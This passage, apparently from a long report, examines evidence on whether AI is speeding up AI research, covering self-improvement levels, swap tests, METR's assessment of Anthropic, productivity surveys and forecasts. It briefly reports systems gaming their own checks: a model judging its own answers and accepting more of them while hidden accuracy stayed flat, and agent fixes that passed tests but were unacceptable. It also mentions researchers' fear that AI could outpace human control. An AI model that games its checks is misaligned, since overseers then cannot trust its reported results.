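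In September 2026, 35 researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a way to sort such systems in a preprint called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Epoch AI scale that Anthropic uses is about how much of the work AI does. This one is about which decisions people hand over. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) gives the five levels:

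- **Level 1:** AI carries out improvements that people designed.
- **Level 2:** AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
- **Level 3:** AI also decides what the model learns next.
- **Level 4:** AI also decides how the model adapts after release.
- **Level 5:** AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers and placed 75.4% at the first two levels and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. A paper can reach Level 5 because its system can edit the improvement process, even if the edits don't help much, so these papers don't show that the last step has already happened. Sustaining gains over several generations of models remains an open problem. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the preprint itself distinguishes recursion in a system's structure from recursion that has an effect.

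Real systems don't always fit the order of the levels either. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the agent that will make later edits, which resembles part of Level 5, but it never decides what a model learns, which is Level 3. A system can also be at Level 5 while people still set its goals, protect its tests and decide whether to release the result.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines whether studies of self-improving AI test for recursion. It distinguishes the *product*, the system that results, from the *improver*, whatever proposes the changes. Suppose a system's score rises from 20 to 30, then to 40 and 50. The product has improved, but the scores would look the same if the improver had never changed and had just had more tries.

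They propose a "swap test" to tell these cases apart. Researchers give an early improver and a later one the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this would mean asking the first agent and one of the best later agents to improve the same simple program. Zhang and colleagues instead compared whole runs with and without a changing improver. Letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but the comparison doesn't isolate how much better the later agents were at making improvements, because they were also working on different code.

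Chen and colleagues read 114 studies, of which 90 describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the resulting system on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes. 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and checked the results, so in most cases nobody knows whether the gain was luck. Twenty-six studies claimed to have produced a better improver, and 4 of them ran a comparison that amounts to a swap test.

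These are failures to test a claim, and some of the claims may still be true. Testing matters, though, because a system can do well by its own standards without getting better at the task. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In another, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was supposed to learn.

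A successful swap test would show that one improver is better than another, but it would not show an explosion. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations, track the resources each generation used, and find that each gain was larger than the last. The argument from Good to Yudkowsky has always lacked a measurement much like this.

### Faster training code and low-hanging apples

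Anthropic has given successive models the same optimisation task, which makes it easier to see how the models have changed. Each model receives code that trains a small language model and is scored on how fast it makes that code run. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for its best model in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

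In less than a year, AI went from doing somewhat worse than a person given a working day to doing far better. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster, because the test starts with code that leaves plenty of room for improvement, while engineers have already worked hard on the code for frontier models. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a better guide to how much one successful optimisation saves on a frontier model, although it comes from an older system.

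NanoGPT is a harder test because people have already improved it heavily. It is a small open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training models like GPT-2, and programmers compete to make it train faster. In a 2025 benchmark that Shi and colleagues cite, the best agents had trouble reproducing improvements people had already found, even with detailed hints. METR has since used NanoGPT to estimate an *expenditure horizon*. This measures an agent's limit in money, while the better-known time horizon measures it in hours of human work.

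Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model is one way to think about such a limit. In it, possible improvements are like apples on a tree. The low ones are easy to pick, and each picker can reach only so high. An agent may pick the low apples much faster than a person but then be unable to reach any more, however long it tries.

Suppose a training program takes 60 minutes to run and has ten possible improvements, each of which cuts the running time by 10%. An agent can find six of them for $100 each but will never find the other four. People can find any of them for $5,000 each. The agent gets the time down to about 32 minutes for $600. Spending another $600,000 on the same agent would find no more improvements, while people could find the other four for $20,000 and get the time down to about 21 minutes. If people had already found the six easy improvements, the agent would have found none.

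So an agent can look far better than people in a short test and far worse in a long one. The model also helps explain why the same kind of AI might double one company's training speed but cut another's training time by 1%.

For recursive self-improvement, much depends on how many new improvements each better model can find. If a faster training program leads to a model that can find only slightly harder improvements, the loop soon stalls. New chips and new kinds of models can also create room for improvement, since they need new code that nobody has optimised. A model that thought of an entirely new training method would open up a new set of improvements, but these tests give little information about that because they start with a program and a fixed goal.

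Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026) that attempts by Karpathy and others to have AI train and improve AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, argued that companies are now much closer to such leaps, citing the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does. This growth doesn't settle the disagreement, because the share could keep rising for a while even if AI made only the easier improvements.

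### Open-ended research

Unlike optimisation tasks, much research has no score, so somebody has to decide what the question means, which experiment would answer it and whether the result is worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They used research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers.

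The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' two papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have worked on a question for months may be hard to please when someone else answers it differently. Conference reviewers also reject most papers written by people. Still, the agents' ability to build and run what the research needed was not enough to produce research that experts in the subject would accept.

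Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had AI agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and came close to solving it entirely.

The comparison favors the agents a little, because they worked for 800 hours, while two people working 40 hours each would have worked for 80. But being able to do 800 hours of work quickly is one of the main advantages AI has over human researchers, so it would be odd to ignore it.

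The more important difference from the NeurIPS projects is probably that results on the safety problem can be scored. Researchers can train the stronger model on the weaker one's answers, then measure how close it comes to its performance when trained on correct answers. An agent can try an idea, check the score and try again without a person judging each result. People had still chosen a problem that could be scored this way.

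Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that the same two gaps exist in everyday AI development. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

### People working with AI

In the experiments above, agents worked mostly by themselves. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI helped people. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects that they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could, although the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

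The trial is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the tools were several generations older and the programmers knew their projects so well that AI had less to offer them than it would a newcomer. It is still a good reason to measure the time people save instead of asking them to estimate it.

METR started a second trial later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld the tasks where they most wanted to use it. As AI gets more useful, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it for a comparison.

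METR also had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from the projects in the first trial. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. People who read the solutions found none that a project could accept without further work, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. Newer models would do better, but there was the same gap between passing a test and doing acceptable work in the AI-written research papers a year later.

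In these experiments, AI has done best where a program can easily check whether a change worked, and worse where somebody has to judge the result. A large part of AI research can be checked by a program, and companies can increase that share by finding good automatic scores for things that people now judge. AI could then take over more of the research without getting better at judgement. But someone still has to notice when a score stops measuring what matters. The agents in A-Evolve-Training noticed because they had a second score to compare with the first and a rule about which one to believe.

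## What records from inside AI companies show

An experiment can show how well an agent does one job, but not how much faster a whole company is working. AI companies have relevant records, such as the scores of unreleased models, the compute that each team uses and the code that each person adds. They publish only a small part of these records, and they choose which part. The main exception is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for which the company let outsiders examine its internal data.

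### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it could see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and the volume of code. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though particularly sensitive topics were off limits.

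METR drew its own conclusions but relied heavily on Anthropic for evidence. Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR's staff, collected data for them and did some of the analysis. METR called the information it received "relatively narrow", The Indian Express reports, and Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests. METR takes no payment for its work, according to ETV Bharat, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

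METR's main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project staff hold this view, but the team still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence.

METR had reasons to expect a smaller speed-up than it found. Research has diminishing returns and has depended on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably require a large increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and thezvi says that METR's own team also hadn't expected a substantial one. That makes it less likely that the team found an acceleration because it was looking for one.

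### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's central number comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on the method, explains that Anthropic uses item response theory, which examiners also use when students have answered different questions. The method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

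Anthropic looks for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and comparing their slopes. If its models gained 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9. METR estimates a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, Anthropic's progress over the past year would have taken about two years.

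Anthropic's own published estimates were lower, at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and later 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The first finished training in July and the last in September or October.

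Including the unreleased models raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 and helps distinguish a lasting speedup from a one-time jump. With only the released models, thezvi explains, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually large model adds an extra 5. The index rises by 15 points that year, so progress seems 1.5 times as fast, but the next year it rises by 10 again. If the pace has really changed, the gap between later models and the old trend will keep growing.

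Anthropic's newer models seem to be increasing their lead over older ones. But there are only a few of them, and outsiders can't test models the company hasn't released.

METR lists other weaknesses in the index, including its focus on tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in other work. METR's own research gives some support to this concern. According to its *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark used for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

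Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Suppose a normal rate is 13 points a year and Anthropic's was only 10. A rise to 19 would then be 1.9 times the company's old pace but about 1.5 times the normal one.

METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it saw had increased again recently, which a single average for the past year would hide. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

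### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

Companies usually get better models partly by using more compute to train them. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain an acceleration in progress only if it began growing faster. METR estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and better algorithms, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

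METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, Infobae reports, though METR considers this number very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, that share means AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. The interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but also with a smaller effect.

AI's share has grown over time. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic also credited people with at least part of the later progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company describing the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview as "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance".

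Both accounts can be true, because Mythos Preview came out in the spring and METR's 80% figure is for October, but AI's contribution would have had to grow very quickly in about half a year. Anthropic also limited its claim to the gains it could identify, which leaves out many small time savings that nobody would connect with a particular improvement.

ETV Bharat reports that AI still mostly assists researchers and can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So an AI company can apparently double its pace well before full automation.

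This also makes it hard to separate the human contribution from AI's. If a researcher has an idea, Claude writes the code and runs twenty versions of the experiment, and the researcher recognises which result matters, neither could have produced the improvement as quickly alone. Estimating AI's share requires comparing what happened with what the same people would have done without AI, which nobody can observe.

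### Did extra research compute do much of the work?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in this research compute accounts for a large part of the acceleration METR credits to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas and code to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for research.

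His calculation uses an equation from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. Suppose AI doubles the labour and the company also doubles its research compute. The extra labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so together they double it. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying that split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI reduces AI's share to 44%.

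If compute for research had not grown, AI would have had to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the pace. So if Tadepalli is right, the speed-up at Anthropic required much less help from AI than it seems.

The weak point is that Tadepalli calculates how much research compute Anthropic would want, rather than how much it added. Chips are scarce, so a company can't always get twice as many, and may have to take them from customers or training runs. If AI doubled research labour while research compute rose by only 30% more than it otherwise would have, labour would account for about 76% of the combined effect, and AI for about 61% of the whole acceleration.

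AI's share of the speed-up also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. METR's larger share is reasonable in that sense. But Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if a government limited research compute. In the example with everything doubled, such a limit would have cut the speed-up from 2 to about 1.5, even with the same AI.

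### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and say whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed material, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR couldn't clearly describe some of this material without revealing what it was.

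The public can therefore follow the argument from the AECI but little of the rest. METR's discussion of possible bottlenecks is largely missing, according to thezvi. This is a serious gap because the bottlenecks matter most for what happens next. METR saw no good evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

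Much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Access to it would not have settled everything, but it would have let other experts debate the interpretations. METR acknowledges that, without this access, people have to rely on its judgement far more than they should for a question this important.

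Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He thinks AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on two grounds, which ETV Bharat prints in full: the information is commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

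The second reason is fair, because a list of which methods produced the gains would help anybody who wanted to copy them. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, not from everyone who might check METR's work. In thezvi, Mowshowitz suggests that the United States Congress should demand to see the full report. A small group of reviewers bound to secrecy could check it instead.

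Anthropic also has conflicting interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration makes the company look reckless. According to ETV Bharat, METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

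### What employees say about their own productivity

Anthropic's staff report far larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Todd reports still lower figures from earlier in the year, with a median of 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and an average of 4 times for Mythos Preview.

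METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence. Infobae reports that people answered quickly, and making individuals more productive doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

Under Greenblatt's equation, progress would be almost four times as fast if AI really multiplied research labour by 12 and research compute stayed on its earlier path. METR's estimate is about half that, even though it includes the effect of any extra compute Anthropic used. Either the employees overestimate how much AI helps them or much of the extra work does little for the next model, and probably both are true.

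A real increase in work can add little value. Suppose a researcher used to have time for one experiment a week and chose the most promising one. With AI she runs twelve, but the other eleven are ones she used to think weren't worth her time. One of them may turn out to be important, but on average they will teach her less than the first.

METR has looked for a way to estimate the gain without relying on people's own impressions. In February 2026, Amy Deng examined 5,305 records of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether such records could give an upper bound. Adding up how long each task would have taken by hand overestimates the gain, because nobody would have done all of those tasks by hand. The twelve experiments present much the same difficulty.

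In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In its first trial with programmers, participants thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint about the fourfold figure. It asks exactly what Anthropic asked and how long people spent answering, and suggests that the company stop publishing such surveys if it doesn't think they mean much. According to Todd, Greenblatt estimated that labour productivity rose by a factor of about 1.6, which Todd calculates would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a true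 fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress.

In another Anthropic survey, one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Nobody had thought this of Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents.

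Outside Anthropic, the reported gains are much smaller. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The survey covered the tools of early 2026 and asked about value, so it isn't directly comparable with the polls at Anthropic. METR doubts that the gains are as large as people said.

The polls may be a better guide to direction than to size. If respondents always overestimate the benefit by the same factor, a rise from 6 to 12 still means that it has doubled. For self-sustaining acceleration, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. A doubling of research effort would meet that condition if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. If labour doubled but research compute did not, research effort would rise by 46%, and the gap would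 have to be less than about 2.7 points. But this calculation gives the polls more weight than METR does, and the October respondents may have been different people, or had a different sort of work, from those who answered earlier.

### Code, research tasks and agents

The companies also publish measures that don't depend on how productive people feel. They count different things, and the companies do the rating themselves.

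| Measure | What the company reports | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | More than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Automated research intern | By September 2026, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days | OpenAI |
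| Compute for coding agents | A 100-fold rise in six months in their share of OpenAI's research compute | OpenAI |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest to measure and perhaps the least informative about progress. A line that changes how a model learns counts the same as a line that changes the colour of a chart. The share also doesn't measure how much work people have stopped doing. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, people wrote the other 20%, or about 1.6 times as much per day as they added in 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, people wrote about 0.8 times as much. In either case, most of Claude's code is in addition to what people used to write, and its value depends on whether anybody needed it.

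Anthropic's automation index comes closer to answering the question because it covers research and development more broadly and only counts work that reaches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person just supervises. The index rose very fast, from under 1% to 26% in six months. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a newer model may rate its own contribution differently from an older one, so the index could change even if the work didn't.

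Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it would not explain a doubling. If it represents a share of working time and Claude's part now takes people no time, they still have to do the other 74%, so they finish at most 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the speed-up would have to come from help with tasks that people still lead, extra compute or other improvements. That fits METR's finding that Anthropic's gains come mostly from AI assistance, so a company could speed up a lot before its automation index got very high.

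In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its "research intern" milestone, which it had defined itself and assessed by its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has set March 2028 as the date for its next goal, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and AI safety research.

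The 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute measures the resources OpenAI gives the agents, but doesn't directly measure what they produce. That share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%, but only the second rise would mean that OpenAI had reorganised its research around agents.

### The public trend looks steady

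Epoch AI's public index doesn't show the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. With data up to September 2026, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. This pace is fast by older standards but has hardly changed since 2024.

Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI's public index only has scores for models outsiders can test, while METR's case relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The two indexes also cover different tasks. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely for signs of a feedback loop, because programming agents do more of the work of AI research.

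Points on one index aren't equal to points on the other, and Todd mentions that Anthropic seems to have set its scale slightly wrong, which made its scores too high. This probably doesn't affect the comparison much. If every score is too high by the same amount or percentage, the slopes before and after October 2025 are off by the same factor, if at all, so METR's ratio of 1.9 between them doesn't change.

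Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. In the spring, outside analysts estimated that Mythos Preview was on trend on the public index, while Anthropic's index showed six months of progress in two. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that both claims used the same Anthropic scores. Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend for Anthropic's earlier models, but about level with the trend for the best models from any company. Todd notes that Anthropic had previously been behind on the index.

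A company that is behind its competitors can improve faster than they do, partly by adopting methods they have already found. It loses that advantage once it takes the lead, so catching up won't explain the results if Anthropic's newer models are also well above the public trend. Epoch AI could check whether they are by scoring them after Anthropic releases them, although the company will probably have better models by then.

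### Naam and the length of real tasks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks every kind of benchmark makes AI look more capable than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizon, and some predict that next year AI will do tasks that would take a person years.

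According to Naam, the companies' data show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to benchmarks needing tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research has unclear goals, missing information and colleagues who want something slightly different. METR accepts that the gap exists and has been trying to make its tests more realistic.

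This is good evidence against assuming that AI can do any job of the length shown on a benchmark chart. It is weaker evidence against an acceleration, because Naam compares the data with forecasts, while METR compares Anthropic with its own past. If a forecast has task lengths doubling every month, it predicts a 16-fold increase from June to October. If they only double in those four months, the forecast is badly wrong, but growth is still faster than between 2019 and 2025, when doubling took seven months on average.

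The task lengths in these records also depend on what people choose to delegate. If researchers don't yet trust an agent with a two-week project, the company will have few records of agents completing one, even if agents could. People may also delegate only the long tasks that suit agents, which would make AI look better at long tasks in general than it is.

Naam and METR also looked at different companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's estimate of a doubling is for well-specified tasks, and METR is even less sure how far the speed-up extends to work with vaguer goals. If Anthropic published monthly figures for the length of its agents' real tasks and how often a person had to step in, outsiders could see whether the faster rise on its index also appears in its everyday research.

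## What researchers and forecasters expect

Outsiders see little of the companies' records, and models of the feedback loop depend on inputs that nobody has measured well. Many people therefore ask what AI researchers and forecasters expect. Their answers vary widely, partly because they are answering different questions.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at AI conferences, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier company, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and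 two were at nonprofits. The abstract calls them all "leading researchers", although five of the nine academics were PhD students.

The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, which milestones would signal one, whether companies would release AI that can do research, and what the risks and remedies were. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They didn't ask for probabilities, so the results show how many interviewees held each opinion.

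Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen thought it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI gets good at programming, takes over parts of research and eventually does whole projects.

Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the former harder. Two participants thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

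Twenty people gave a clear answer about whether companies would release AI that can do research. Ten expected companies to keep it to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Anthropic has since used its most capable models internally for months without releasing them, as the first group predicted.

Company and university researchers disagreed most about how clear the path to automated research is. Those at frontier companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while several academics saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement. A PhD student said academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

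One possible explanation is that people inside the companies have watched earlier objections fail. Another is that believers are more likely to leave a university for an AI company. Some participants also pointed out that companies have to impress investors. The study included only seven current company researchers and nine academics, too few to distinguish between these explanations. Field also devised the categories alone and used Claude to sort some of the answers, and no second person checked the results.

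### The odds of a threefold acceleration

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a small survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants did give probabilities. Eight were what METR calls experts, people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI. The other ten were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events in general. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the superforecasters gave a median 8% chance.

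The pace of growth in *effective compute* had to triple. Effective compute combines additional computing power with better algorithms, so if a company uses twice as much compute and its new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen fourfold. METR asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

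If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a million-fold in all. A threefold acceleration would then mean the same million-fold growth in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

METR also asked what evidence would change the forecasts. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would hardly change, at 20.5%. The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration.

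METR's November assessment of Anthropic is relevant to the forecast but does not settle it. The company's pace had roughly doubled for about one year, but METR compared it with 2024 and 2025 rather than with 2018 to 2024, and progress had probably already sped up between those periods. In an April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Barry found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

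If the pace in 2024 and 2025 was already 1.5 times that of the earlier period, doubling it would be enough. The doubled pace would still have to last two years, starting no later than the beginning of 2027. A probability of 8% therefore now looks low, but it is too early to say that the answer will be yes.

### Dated forecasts from 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there is a 60% or more chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He means an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his estimate for 2027 as 30%.

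Clark based this mainly on public benchmarks. The best score on SWE-bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The best score on a test of reproducing published papers' results from their code rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in about 15 months. Agents were weaker at post-training small models, where the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers.

Clark admits that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but he doubts that it has to. He thinks most AI research consists of making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The researchers who told Field and colleagues that ideas were the hard part might accept all of Clark's benchmark results and still reject his forecast.

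The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey, which the institute launched in June 2025 and repeats with new questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each round. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported a median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. To meet the survey's demanding definition, AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

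The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

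| Forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, August 2025 | Effective compute grows as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024 | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
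| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could build its own successor more slowly than people would, which would meet Clark's definition without any acceleration. A company could also reach the Superhuman AI Researcher stage and keep its staff, because people and AI together might do better than AI alone.

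But different definitions don't explain the whole gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The last event in the table is about as demanding as the one the panel forecast, yet the two groups' forecasts are decades apart. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, but that seems unlikely to account for a difference of more than 20 years.

### Revisions after METR's assessment

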